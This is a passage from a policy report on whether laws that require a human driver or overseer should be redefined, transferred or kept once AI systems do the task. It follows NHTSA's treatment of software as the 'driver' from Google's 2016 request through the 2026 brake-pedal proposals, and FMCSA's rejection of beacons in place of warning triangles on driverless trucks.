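# When AI Is the Operator: Redefining or Keeping Legal Requirements for a Human

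## What does a law assume when it requires a human operator?

*N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1226* requires a person who operates a motor vehicle to keep at least one hand (or a prosthetic device, if the driver is disabled) on the steering mechanism while the vehicle is moving. When a car steers itself with nobody in the front seat, it is unclear what the rule requires. Perhaps the car breaks the law on every trip because no hand is on the wheel. Perhaps the rule does not apply, because it binds a person who operates the vehicle and there is no such person. Or perhaps the person is the company that runs the car, since lawyers use "legal person" for entities such as companies and "natural person" for human beings. The company would then have a duty to supply a hand.

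Many laws require a driver, a pilot, a reactor operator or an official who decides. Most of their drafters weren't trying to exclude machines, because no machine could do the work at the time. Most US vehicle safety rules are decades old and took a human driver for granted, as the Associated Press reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). When an AI system takes over the task, a regulator can interpret "driver" to include the software, a legislature can rewrite the rule, or either can insist on a human. The best choice depends largely on what the human was there for, though the kind of legal text that contains the requirement determines which options are lawful.

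### Four jobs for a required human

The simplest assumption is that the human will perform the task. US cars, for example, must have windshield wipers and defrosters. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for new vehicles, proposed changing these two requirements in March (NHTSA 2026), it traced both to the premise that a person needs a clear view through the windshield to drive safely. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, does not rely on a view through the windshield, so most of the reason for the requirements disappears when no person is driving. Part of it still applies to the ADS's sensors, and NHTSA warned that a failure to keep them clear could count as a safety defect.

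A law may instead require a human to act as an overseer, the person a rule assigns to watch an AI system and correct or stop it. According to a summary by the compliance firm J. J. Keller, New York's rules for testing automated cars called for a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take control whenever safe and lawful driving required it. That driver might go hours without intervening and still be doing the job.

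A human operator's job also includes answering for the result. When a human driver runs a red light, the police know whom to fine. The law can give this job to someone who was nowhere near the car. *S. 10473* (2026), a New York State Senate bill introduced in May, would make the owner of a driverless car liable for its traffic violations, with the notice sent to the owner by first-class mail.

The remaining purpose of requiring a human is to give an affected person a human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, such as a bank's automatic refusal of a loan. A driver is required for the sake of a safe trip, which a machine can provide if it drives as safely as a person. But a machine can't fulfil a loan applicant's right to a human decision, however accurate it is.

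Watching and deciding are easy to confuse because both may involve a person sitting at a screen while software does most of the work. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by the human's causal role. A human is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution, and "on the loop" if the process produces its decision by default but the human can prevent or change it. The paper compares the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

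A clerk who must sign before a benefit claim is refused is a gate, even if she signs everything that reaches her desk. She is a switch if the refusal takes effect unless she objects within ten minutes. When a car brakes by itself in an emergency, the human is hardly a switch, because the braking is over before anyone can react. A person can at most adjust the settings beforehand. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as calling for a gate. They argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, instead calls for an overseer on the loop who has the information, capacity and authority to intervene effectively. Both articles are human-oversight clauses, which require a human to supervise, review or make a decision in which an AI system takes part. Classifying the human as a gate or a switch does not settle who is accountable for the result.

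A single word such as "driver" can cover several of these jobs, along with chores that do not quite fit any of them. According to the Georgia Department of Public Safety's *Emergency Warning Devices*, a guide to the rules for stopped vehicles, the driver must switch on the hazard flashers immediately and have warning devices in place within ten minutes. Software can switch on the flashers, but it cannot walk back along the shoulder to set out a reflective triangle.

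The New York State Senate bill had to divide up the role of "driver." When the ADS is engaged, it counts as the "driver or operator" for judging compliance with traffic law. It also counts as licensed, and as satisfying "electronically" every physical act that the law demands of a driver. The owner pays for violations and reports crashes. The vehicle must remain at the scene of a crash when a driver would have had to. The police must have a way to reach a "fleet support specialist" whenever the car is running. The bill exempts these vehicles from section 1226, which requires a hand on the wheel.

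In regulation, "operator" ordinarily means whoever a rule treats as performing or controlling the regulated activity. The EU AI Act instead uses the word for the companies and bodies in an AI system's supply chain. These include the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A bank that runs a credit-scoring model is therefore an "operator" under the Act even if no human at the bank ever looks at an application. From here on, "operator" has its ordinary regulatory meaning, and the EU's companies are called "provider" and "deployer".

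### Who can change the requirement

How hard it is to remove a human requirement from a rule depends on which layer of law the rule belongs to. The rules on vehicle brakes illustrate these layers well.

The statute ranks highest, and only a legislature can change it. For vehicle safety, the statute is an act of Congress that gives NHTSA the power to set standards. Those standards are regulations, also called legislative rules, which are binding rules that an agency makes under power delegated by a legislature. The agency normally publishes a draft and takes public comment first. One such regulation, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 135, requires a brake control that a driver works by hand or foot.

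An agency that wants to change a regulation has to go through the same procedure again. On June 26, 2026, NHTSA published a proposal to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. In *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency committed to keeping the stopping-distance requirements for all vehicles the standard covers. NHTSA extended the comment period by 30 days after a law firm asked for more time. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that manufacturers remain bound by the old text until a final rule takes effect.

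An agency can act more quickly by issuing an interpretive rule, which states what existing law means. The rule does not require public notice and comment because it does not have the force of law. In January 1975, for example, the Oshkosh Truck Corporation asked whether the air-brake standard allowed a hand lever for the service brakes on a truck that already had a foot control, and NHTSA replied to the company's engineer by letter. The agency's 2016 letter to Google, which called software the driver of a car, is another such interpretation. But an agency can withdraw an interpretation with another letter, and a court may read the law differently.

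An exemption leaves the law's text unchanged but excuses a named applicant or class from meeting it, usually with conditions and a time limit. An agency needs a statute that allows it to grant one. NHTSA handled an application from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, under a federal exemption provision and promised to take public comment before deciding. In July, NHTSA excused Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, wipers and rear visibility. It found that full compliance would prevent Zoox from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, according to NHTSA (2026). The agency controls deployment through "Operational Authorizations," which it can expand as the technology matures.

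Even then, Zoox also needed state and local approval to charge fares, as the Associated Press noted. In the United States the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while states license drivers and write traffic law, so permission from one government does not carry over to the other. New York's hand-on-the-wheel rule is a state statute, so neither NHTSA nor the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can repeal it.

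### Five responses

Lawmakers and regulators who face a requirement of this kind have five responses open to them, though not every body can use every one:

- Redefinition means reading or amending a term such as "driver" so that it covers an AI system, as the New York bill does when it makes the ADS the "driver or operator".
- An equipment condition leaves "driver" alone and applies a requirement only where human controls are present, which is how NHTSA would treat wipers: a vehicle with "manually operated driving controls" must have them even if it also has an ADS.
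- A duty transfer moves the human operator's legal duties to a named company or person, such as the owner who receives the traffic fine.
- An exemption excuses one applicant or class for a time, as with Zoox.
- Keeping the human means holding to the requirement or writing a stricter one, and the New York State Senate's *Take the Wheel Act* (2026), a rival bill, would require every vehicle for hire to have a human driver physically present, behind the steering wheel and "engaged in the task of driving".

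Drafters combine these responses. S. 10473 contains a redefinition, a duty transfer and an equipment condition, and it would apply only in Albany and Rensselaer counties and expire in July 2028. The combination has a practical purpose, because a bill that only made the software the driver would leave nobody to pay the fine. An equipment condition can settle whether a car needs a pedal, but not whether anyone should be watching the car. Where the human's job is to give an affected person a human decision, only keeping the human achieves that. The other responses can at most change who owes the decision or remove the right to it.

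### The position in late 2026

Alphabet's Waymo carries paying passengers in driverless cars and provides more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. On November 11 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On ordinary streets the driver's seat is empty, but remote staff can help a car that runs into trouble, so part of the monitoring now happens outside the car. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes".

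Other places have so far kept the human driver. New York's governor dropped a plan for driverless pilot programs in February after labor unions and others opposed it, and no company may run a driverless service in the state (Jefferson, 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). A proposal in Minneapolis would require a human behind the wheel. Safety is a large part of the case for it, but protecting drivers' livelihoods is a larger part, according to Hughes (2026) in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*. Protecting livelihoods is a reason to require a human whatever the human does in the car, and evidence about crash rates does not address it.

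The question has also reached office work through AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions with little human direction. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of that work, reports that the leading models can complete tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

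AI models still fall short on some work that depends on judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included the two strongest models on Epoch AI's own capability index. An agent may therefore be able to perform a job for days without stopping and still be a poor substitute for the person whose judgment a law was written to secure.

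European lawmakers drew up the AI Act before AI agents were in wide use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes responsibility can be divided among human actors with clearly separate roles. It predicts that this assumption will work poorly once agents act and adapt on their own. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, were delayed this year and now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. Regulators therefore have a year or more before any company has to appoint an overseer, and can use that time to work out what overseeing a fast-moving agent would require a person to be able to do.

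## What happened when a US agency called software the driver?

In November 2015 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, wrote to NHTSA to ask how Google could certify that a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal met the federal safety standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and sell them without NHTSA's prior approval. The agency later buys some and tests whether they comply, so a company that misreads a standard may learn of its mistake only when it has to recall the cars.

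Google had deliberately left out the controls because it believed that its software would consistently make the safest decisions, and it worried that passengers with a pedal or a turn-signal stalk might try to override them. But many of the standards use "the driver" as the reference point for where a control, mirror or warning light must go. Section 571.3 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines the driver for these standards as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody riding in Google's car fitted that description.

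### Three readings of one word

Google suggested three ways to interpret the rules. NHTSA could treat "driver" as meaningless for this car, so that provisions mentioning a driver would not apply. It could read "driver" and "operator" as the software. Or it could read "driver's position" as the left front seat, whether or not the person sitting there could control anything. Google wanted NHTSA to use different readings for different provisions, depending on which would let Google certify the car without changing the design.

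NHTSA (2016) replied on February 4 and interpreted the driver of Google's car to be its software. Its chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, reasoned that even a passenger who found the steering mechanism and sat right behind it would be unable to drive. If no occupant can drive, he concluded, the better reading is that the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". NHTSA classed the software as an item of motor vehicle equipment, a legal category that also includes tires and headlamps.

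This reading keeps one element of the definition, control of the steering, and drops the rest. Software is not an occupant, and it doesn't sit. NHTSA evidently saw the strain, because it promised to consider a rulemaking to update the definition. A more literal reader could have concluded that Google's car simply had no driver, which was the first option on Google's list. That would have switched off the requirements for mirrors and warning lights with nothing in their place, and NHTSA noted that Google had not yet shown any standard to be unnecessary for its car. (Whether a court would have upheld the software reading is a separate matter.)

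Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx called the interpretation "significant", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) reported. He added that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met rigorous federal standards, and this second point turned out to matter more for Google.

### A driver with no feet and no eyes

NHTSA warned Google that calling the software the driver did not settle whether the car complied. For each standard, Google still had to show that its software met a requirement written for human drivers.

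The clearest failure was under Standard No. 135, which requires a "foot control" for the service brakes, the ones used in ordinary driving. NHTSA agreed that the software was the driver for this purpose, but noted that it had neither feet nor hands and concluded that the car would not comply. Google had argued that the software could apply the brakes electronically and pass every performance test in the standard. But the standard required a pedal as well as a stopping distance, so redefining "driver" could not make a car without a pedal compliant. In a footnote, NHTSA suggested that Google might also reconsider its view that nobody would ever need a brake pedal.

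The same obstacle arose with the lighting standard, No. 108, even though NHTSA was sympathetic to Google's position. The standard requires that turn signals cancel themselves when the steering wheel rotates back. Google said its signals would cancel according to the position of the steering rack, the part that a steering wheel moves in an ordinary car. NHTSA accepted that it would have intended this if cars without steering wheels had existed when it wrote the rule. It also agreed that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel. But the same paragraph of No. 108 requires a "manually operated control" for cancelling the signal, and another requires that the driver be able to switch between high and low beams with a simple movement of the "hand or foot". NHTSA held that it could not set those words aside through interpretation.

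The rear visibility standard posed a measurement problem. Standard No. 111 requires mirrors and a camera image that give the driver a view of specified areas behind the car. NHTSA agreed that the car could send this information to the software instead, but its test procedure measures the image from the position of the driver's eyes, and software has no eye position. The agency would not treat the car as compliant until it had new criteria for deciding whether sensors provide software with information as good as mirrors provide a person, and a way to test those criteria.

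NHTSA ran into this problem repeatedly. Standard No. 101 requires certain controls to be "operable by" the driver and certain warning lights to be "visible to" the driver. NHTSA wrote that it would need a rulemaking just to determine what those phrases mean for software. Standard No. 126 covers electronic stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Its test refers to the angle of the steering wheel in degrees, but Google's car had no steering wheel.

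Treating the software as the driver did help where the only obstacle was who had to act. NHTSA had previously interpreted the rule on hazard flashers as forbidding a car to start them automatically, because the driver had to control them. Once the software counted as the driver, it could start them. Standard No. 114, which guards against cars rolling away, requires the service brake "to be depressed" before the transmission can leave park. NHTSA accepted that this wording does not necessarily require a human foot, but it still wanted more information about how the software would apply the brake.

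Google asked NHTSA to interpret "driver" or "operator" as the software in 21 provisions, and NHTSA agreed for nearly all of them. But NHTSA prefaced its answers by saying that it could not treat the car as compliant with these requirements until it had criteria and tests for them. In the meantime, Google could apply for exemptions.

### Why a passenger could not be the driver

Google's other list contained 30 provisions in which it wanted "driver" to mean the person in the left front seat. Many concerned warnings, such as the lights for brake failure and low tire pressure. Google's request made some practical sense, because a passenger can at least act on a warning by getting out or calling the company.

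NHTSA refused to treat a passenger as the driver for the warnings. It had defined the driver as whatever controls the steering, which in Google's car was the software. This reading was consistent but rather odd, because the occupant protection standard requires a seat-belt warning at the driver's seating position, and when software is the driver, no human necessarily receives it. NHTSA could only make non-binding suggestions. It recommended that Google sound an alarm whenever any occupied seat had an unfastened belt, and encouraged the company to put the light for a stability-control fault where a passenger could see it and decide not to ride.

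NHTSA was more flexible where "driver" only marked a location. Ten of the provisions refer to things like the driver's side of the car or the pillar beside the driver's seat, and the agency let Google use the left side, as is customary. The definition of "driver" did not matter for a rule on brake wear, because the manufacturer may either warn the driver or provide a way to inspect the linings by eye, and Google could choose the inspection.

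The standards thus used "driver" to mean the one who acts, the one who receives information, and a location in the cabin. In an ordinary car these coincide, so the drafters had no reason to separate them. Google's requests were partly opportunistic, but they also reflected a real split between the word's meanings. NHTSA kept one meaning and left the provisions that didn't fit it for later rulemaking.

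### What NHTSA thought an interpretation could do

NHTSA acknowledged that its power to interpret the law was limited. An interpretation describes what an existing law means. It can clarify a term or draw a sharper line than the text does, but it may not make a substantive change or contradict clear language, even if the agency thinks the result would be good policy. NHTSA conceded that rulemaking is slow and can be a poor fit for fast-changing technology, but it did not think this gave it any extra power to interpret.

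NHTSA also limited the letter to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to change or revoke it. The letter was only guidance, as NHTSA describes all its interpretations. Google therefore had little it could rely on to build a car, even though the agency had called software the driver.

### The 2020 retreat on testing

In December 2020 NHTSA withdrew the letter's statements that a manufacturer could certify a car only if the agency was able to test it, but it left in place the idea that software could be the driver.

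The notice (NHTSA, 2020) used stability control as its example. The official test requires a machine to turn the steering wheel in a precise pattern. Under the 2016 letter, a car without a steering wheel could not pass, even if an otherwise identical car with one would have. The letter had in effect required manufacturers to fit a steering wheel for the test.

NHTSA now concluded that this was a mistake of law. Since at least the early 1970s, it had told manufacturers that its test procedures were for its own use and that they could rely on simulation or engineering analysis if they took reasonable care. NHTSA had departed from that position in the letter without saying so. It cited a Supreme Court decision, *FCC v. Fox*, under which an agency should ordinarily show that it knows it is changing course. Because of the letter, some manufacturers felt unable to certify vehicles that NHTSA couldn't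 test using its procedures as written, while others went on certifying them.

Under the notice, a car without a brake pedal still could not comply with Standard No. 135. NHTSA distinguished features that a standard requires from those used only to carry out a test. The steering wheel in the stability test is only a means of testing, so a manufacturer may leave it out and show by other evidence that the system performs as required. No. 135, however, requires a foot control for the brakes. Without that requirement, NHTSA explained, a company could certify a car without a pedal even though the road tests call for force on one.

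In theory, this made the software reading more valuable. The main objection in 2016 to applying that reading to the rule that controls be "operable by" the driver had been that NHTSA could not verify compliance. A company could now argue that its software is the driver, that the software can operate the controls, and that the company has good evidence of both. This is an inference from the two documents together, and relying on it would be risky for a manufacturer.

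The earlier position had some merit, however, because an agency that cannot run its own test depends more heavily on evidence from the company it regulates. NHTSA undertook to find other ways to decide whether such a vehicle meets the safety need behind a standard, but that is less definite than a test with a published procedure.

### From "driver" to "driving controls"

The next step avoided the word altogether. In March 2022 NHTSA amended its crashworthiness standards, which cover the protection of people inside the car through seats, belts, air bags and the like. In NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), the agency gave four reasons for leaving the definition of "driver" as it was:

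- The word appears throughout the safety standards, and NHTSA had not finished researching what a change would do to the ones outside this rule.
- The amendments it was making did not depend on deciding what a driver is.
- A better occasion might come later, perhaps when it defined the automated driving system itself.
- Leaving the definition alone fitted the advice it had received in a research project on the standards.

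These are reasons for postponing the question, not for concluding that software cannot be a driver. Several commenters proposed new definitions anyway, and NHTSA replied that none addressed its four concerns. Some wanted to write "human driver" or "conventional driver". NHTSA thought "human" was superfluous because the definition already refers to an "occupant". That is hard to reconcile with the 2016 letter, in which NHTSA applied the same definition to a piece of equipment.

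NHTSA introduced the term "manually operated driving controls" for a system of controls that an occupant uses for sustained, real-time steering or speed control. The controls must be placed where an occupant can use them, but they count even when nobody is using them. The driver's seat is then any seat with immediate access to such controls.

If the left front seat has a steering wheel and pedals, it is a driver's seat and the old requirements for drivers' seats apply. If it has none, it is a passenger seat and must give the protection that the standards already required for the right front seat. In a car whose controls fold away, the seat becomes a passenger seat once they are stowed. The classification depends on the controls, regardless of who or what is driving. According to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues occupant protection safety standards for automated driving system equipped vehicles*,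 the standards on injuries from the steering column no longer apply to cars without steering controls.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted the definition to cover only controls permanently attached in a fixed place, and to exclude joysticks, tablets and wireless remotes. Tesla wanted it to allow for a passenger steering with a phone or tablet. NHTSA accepted neither proposal. It had traditional controls in mind, and it put off deciding how to treat a car whose only control is a joystick. It said remote controls fall outside the definition because an occupant has to be able to use the controls.

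NHTSA estimated that leaving out redundant controls would save about $995 per vehicle. It estimated total savings for 2050 at about $20 million to $2.5 billion in present value. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about whether cars without manual controls will make up 1 percent or 31 percent of sales.

### The safety groups' objections

About 25 of the 45 commenters on the 2022 rule agreed that it was needed. The objectors included some of the best-known US safety organizations. The Center for Auto Safety argued that NHTSA should not let manufacturers remove manual controls until someone had proved that automated cars were at least as safe, since a person might need the controls in an unforeseen emergency. The National Safety Council called the change premature because most of the vehicles that might benefit were still being designed. Consumer Reports thought the rule suitably narrow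 but questioned why the agency was removing barriers instead of requiring proven safety technology.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had a different complaint, that the rule opened a path to market for automated cars while no regulation set out how they must behave on the road.

NHTSA answered that it was addressing a narrow question and that rules on automatic emergency braking were under way separately. It told the Insurance Institute that the existing standards had never prevented a company from deploying an automated driving system in a conventionally equipped car. A car with the required steering wheel, pedals and other equipment can meet the standards with software driving.

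This reply is correct, but NHTSA may have conceded more than it intended. The federal standards required equipment for a human driver but never required the human. The gap that the Insurance Institute described therefore existed before the 2022 rule, which did not close it. The reply is a weaker answer to the Center for Auto Safety, which was concerned with the controls themselves as a backup. In its cost analysis, NHTSA assumed that removing manual steering controls would not affect the safety of travel in these cars. It presented no evidence from road use, and there were few such cars to study.

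### The 2026 proposals

The 2022 rule dealt with surviving a crash, but the standards on avoiding one, including those that had blocked Google, still assumed a human driver. NHTSA began to address them this year with proposals covering five standards.

The proposal on gear displays is the simplest. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 102 requires a car to show the driver which gear it is in. NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would exempt any vehicle "without manually operated driving controls". The display exists to stop people selecting the wrong gear, but in these vehicles the software stores the gear information and does the shifting. NHTSA decided that the display wouldn't help anyone else either, since it doesn't show what the car is about to do. The agency could not say how many vehicles the change would affect.

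NHTSA (2026) would excuse the same vehicles from the wiper and defroster standards, Nos. 103 and 104. It expects manufacturers to help passengers get out safely, either by letting them see outside or by using sensors to warn them of hazards. Standard No. 110 requires a label with tire information on the "driver's side". The agency proposed letting cars without manual controls carry it on the left, according to the National Law Review. NHTSA had told Google the same thing in a letter ten years earlier.

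The brake proposal of June 26 is the most substantial. It would drop the pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls. Sidley explains that it would also require an on-board system to activate their brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely solely on a signal from outside the vehicle. Tests would use an input that the manufacturer specifies, since there would be no pedal to press. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because passengers need the information to decide whether to use the car. Sidley also mentions that under the existing rule, a passenger might accidentally step on the required pedal and override the software.

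The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who license drivers and register cars, asked NHTSA to wait. AAMVA (2026) argued that firefighters and police rely on manual controls to handle a vehicle in an emergency, particularly one that has stopped working. It also objected that NHTSA had taken no position on how a passenger should be able to make the car stop, and it wanted concrete requirements before the pedal is removed. NHTSA plans to address passengers' ability to stop the car through its power over safety defects for now, and later through performance standards.

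This objection is stronger for brakes than for gear displays, which have no use when nobody is driving. A person who isn't driving may still want a brake pedal to stop the car or hold it still. NHTSA has not yet had to answer it in a final rule.

The crashworthiness amendments of 2022 are final and in force. As of early December 2026, no final rule seems to have appeared on any of the five standards in this year's proposals, and the comment period on brakes closed only in August. A company that wants to sell a car without a pedal still needs an exemption, as Google would have in 2016.

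An updated regulatory agenda also adds rear visibility and stability control to the list of pending changes, according to Sidley. These are two of the standards that treating software as the driver could not satisfy. In October NHTSA proposed cyan lights and other equipment specifications for vehicles that only software can drive. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, criticized the proposal as suiting one company. The agency has researched how 81 of its standards apply to new vehicle designs, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the current proposals are complete.

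### Does an equipment condition do the same work as redefinition?

The two techniques sometimes give the same result, as with the driver's seat, but their results differ when a rule mentions the driver's body or need for information.

| Requirement | Software as driver (2016 letter) | Condition on manual controls |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Car fails, because the text demands a foot control | Car may omit the pedal but must stop in the same distance (proposed) |
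| Gear display | Must be in view of the software, with no test for this | Car may omit it (proposed) |
| Windshield wipers | Car cannot certify, because the software has no seating position to measure from | Car may omit them (proposed) |
| Brake warning light | Goes to the software, with no test for this | Must be visible from every seat (proposed) |
| Seat for the driver | Software needs none | Car needs one only if it has manual controls (final) |
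| Tire label | Left side, by custom | Left side, by the text of the rule (proposed) |

The comparison is not quite fair to redefinition, because the 2016 column comes from an interpretation and the other from amendments. Some of the difference is due to the kind of legal text and would have existed whatever words NHTSA chose. If NHTSA had amended section 571.3 in 2016 so that "driver" expressly included software, it would have removed the awkwardness about an "occupant", but No. 135 would still have required a foot control, and the rear-visibility test would still have required a driver with eyes. NHTSA would still have had to amend the brake standard before a car without a pedal could be sold.

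The equipment condition clearly handles warning lights better than a redefinition does. A redefinition gives the software everything the law requires a driver to receive, including information useful only to a person. When NHTSA writes the condition one standard at a time, it has to ask what each requirement was for, and it can then drop the gear display and redirect the brake warning to the passengers. This approach is slower, and more than ten years passed between the letter to Google and the proposal on brake pedals.

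The condition also ignores who is in control, because it depends only on what is in the cabin. As NHTSA applies it, a robotaxi converted from an ordinary car, with its steering wheel still in place, must have working wipers and a gear display even if no human ever drives it. That requirement mostly just adds expense. Remote driving poses a harder problem. If a person in an office steers a car that has no controls inside, the definition treats it the same as a car driven by software, even though its human driver needs to see the road. The brake proposal partly addresses this by ruling out brakes that only an outside signal can activate. AAMVA wants anyone driving remotely to hold a suitable driving credential, which an equipment rule cannot ensure.

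It also cannot replace the driver's judgment. According to Sidley, NHTSA acknowledges that its brake proposal does not address whether a car brakes at the right moment. The old standards could leave that to a state-licensed driver. In June NHTSA also withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary program for companies working on automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). So the Insurance Institute's complaint about the 2022 rule still stands, at least until the agency writes standards for the driving itself.

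NHTSA has started on that work. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda lists a rulemaking on how to assess the performance of automated driving systems. The rulemaking's summary refers to the areas in which such a system would be the "sole driver" of a vehicle. NHTSA could avoid the word "driver" when it was writing about pedals and wipers, but it is using the word again now that it is writing about driving.

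## How have regulators of trucks, drones and nuclear reactors treated the required human?

NHTSA could treat software as the driver because its standards regulate cars, and the driver appears in them mostly as a point of reference. Other regulators write rules for the person operating the machine. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which oversees trucking companies and their drivers, requires a truck driver to hold a commercial license, pass a medical examination, submit to drug tests and take ten hours off before driving for up to eleven hours. If "driver" included software, these rules would impose requirements that software cannot meet, such as drug tests.

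An agency might reply that such rules lapse when no human drives, because software doesn't get tired or take drugs. This reasoning works for rest breaks, but less well for the rule that a driver must re-check the cargo within the first 50 miles of a trip, since a load can shift whether or not a human is driving.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also licenses individuals to fly drones, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses individuals to operate reactors. The three agencies have asked for quite different evidence of safety before reducing the human's role.

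### Eight years of questions about trucks

FMCSA first formally asked for public comment on automated trucks in 2018. It published its latest advance notice, a request for views that comes before any draft rule, in 2023. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*, reports that the agency planned to publish a proposed rule in August 2026 but missed the date. On September 3, the Department of Transportation, which oversees FMCSA, released a national strategy for automated vehicles that included no new date for the proposed rule.

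In the meantime, the department had announced in a 2018 policy statement that FMCSA's rules would no longer assume that a truck's driver is always a human or always on board. The statement resembles NHTSA's letter to Google and left a similar question open, namely which of the driver's many duties the software had to perform. The September strategy supersedes the department's earlier policy statements on automated vehicles, as Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, and it creates no binding obligations.

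The planned rule could change the requirements on licenses, drug and alcohol testing, driving, vehicle parts, inspection and maintenance. According to Lockridge, FMCSA wants to recognize the differences between human drivers and automated systems while keeping its oversight of the motor carrier, the company that runs the trucks. The department is also working on procedures for police and firefighters who reach a truck with nobody in the cab, and on how they would identify hazardous cargo without a driver to hand over the shipping papers.

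Until FMCSA finishes the rule, companies have to deal with the old requirements one at a time. A requirement to do a minor roadside chore has caused the most trouble.

### The warning triangles

A truck driver must set out warning devices when the truck stops on a highway or its shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic. These are usually three reflective triangles, placed at specified distances in front of the truck and behind it. The positions change if the truck has stopped within 500 feet of a curve or the crest of a hill. A separate rule requires a truck's exterior lamps to burn steadily, with a few exceptions.

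Waymo and Aurora, a self-driving truck developer, asked for a five-year exemption from these rules in an application that FMCSA published in March 2023. Their trucks would carry flashing amber beacons high on the cab. The request covered trucks at Level 4 on the standard industry scale, which means they drive themselves under defined conditions and need no human to intervene. The companies told FMCSA that compliance was "not feasible" without a human on board. They could perhaps have argued instead that a duty addressed to "the driver" does not bind a truck without one.

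By statute, FMCSA may grant an exemption only if the result would likely be at least as safe as following the rule. The companies submitted two studies from 2022. In one, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, paid by Waymo, had 48 people drive on a closed track and come upon a stopped truck with either beacons or triangles. In the other, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. About as many motorists slowed or moved over for the beacons as for the triangles.

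Of the 51 public comments, 25 were in favor, 25 expressed concern and one was neutral. The supporters included the National Fraternal Order of Police and the Institute for Safer Trucking, which pointed to the danger drivers face when walking along a highway to set out triangles. Unions, safety groups and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, thought there was too little evidence.

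### Why FMCSA refused in 2024

FMCSA denied the application on December 27, 2024. In *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), it first objected that the companies had specified too little. They wanted permission for themselves and every similar company to use "any configuration of similar effectiveness" anywhere in the country. FMCSA could not tell which beacons it would be approving or how it would monitor them.

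It also criticized the studies. Neither had measured how motorists react to a stopped truck with no warning device, so the motorists may have been reacting to the truck itself. Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes. In both studies, a person apparently switched on the beacons, so the studies gave no evidence that the software would do so in time.

One of FMCSA's criticisms was that beacons drew a slightly lower response than triangles in five of the eight situations that Aurora tested, although the overall response to beacons was higher. If the two devices worked equally well, one would expect small differences in both directions. FMCSA gave more weight to a result from the test track. In daylight, with the truck stopped just after a curve, 9 of 12 drivers detected the truck with beacons and all 12 detected the one with triangles. This is weak evidence by itself, because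 if the devices were equally good, three misses among 24 drivers would all fall on the same device about a fifth of the time.

But the concern about curves has a physical basis. A driver can walk back and put a triangle where approaching traffic will see it before the bend. A beacon stays on the cab, at the far end of the trailer from that traffic, so it has to be visible from farther away to give the same warning. Drivers used judgment in placing the triangle, and the companies had offered nothing to replace that judgment.

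The companies also argued that beacons would spare people from walking into traffic. FMCSA gave this argument no weight because the application covered only trucks that, except in tests, would have no human driver to protect.

The agency left the door open to a narrower request with better-defined beacons, named companies and particular locations.

### From a three-month waiver to a five-year exemption

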